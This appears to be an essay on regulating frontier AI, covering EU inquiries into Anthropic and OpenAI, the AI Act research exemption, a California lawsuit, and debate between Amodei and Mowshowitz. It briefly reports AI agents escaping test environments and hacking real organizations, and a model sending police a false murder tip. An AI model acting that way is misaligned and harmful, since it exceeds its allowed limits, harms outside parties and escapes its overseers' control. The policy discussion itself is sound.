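The European Commission has begun to test whether the law can bind companies more effectively than the principles do. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. A company has a stronger reason to answer the Commission than to answer a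 critic, because the Commission can fine it more than a billion euros.

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the hacking exercises. But the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". Anthropic meant to test its models in isolation, and the models attacked real organizations by mistake, so the wording could support either side. If these lawyers are right, the Commission will have little power over the stage of development at which these accidents happened.

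According to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued in San Francisco on November 12 to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

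The plaintiffs had to rely on general business law because no American statute clearly forbids building a dangerous AI model. They will have to show that they have lost money or property, though California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can do this by diverting its resources to fight the practice it objects to. They will probably find it harder to persuade a judge to stop an entire line of research because of a harm that hasn't happened and that nobody can describe in detail. The suit could also discourage executives from warning about risks if their warnings become evidence against their companies.

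### Too weak or too burdensome?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a careful company can start a "race to the top". He tells recruits who were drawn by one of Anthropic's safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he doubts it helps much if others copy them while racing to build superintelligence.

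Amodei now wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

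Other critics think the existing rules go too far. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and demanded more than the AI Act does. That month, executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral asked the European Union to postpone parts of the Act for two years. President Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI. These critics fear that companies will spend money on lawyers and delay useful products because of dangers that may never appear.

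So far the burden on frontier developers has been fairly light. They mostly have to write plans, run tests and report incidents, and the main duties in SB 53 apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The objection that regulation holds back useful AI is stronger against a limit on the pace of development or a court-ordered halt, since either would hold back models that design medicines along with those that hack hospitals.

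Incident reporting is cheap, and it works for accidents nobody predicted. But California's reporting period starts only when a company discovers the incident, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false murder tip.
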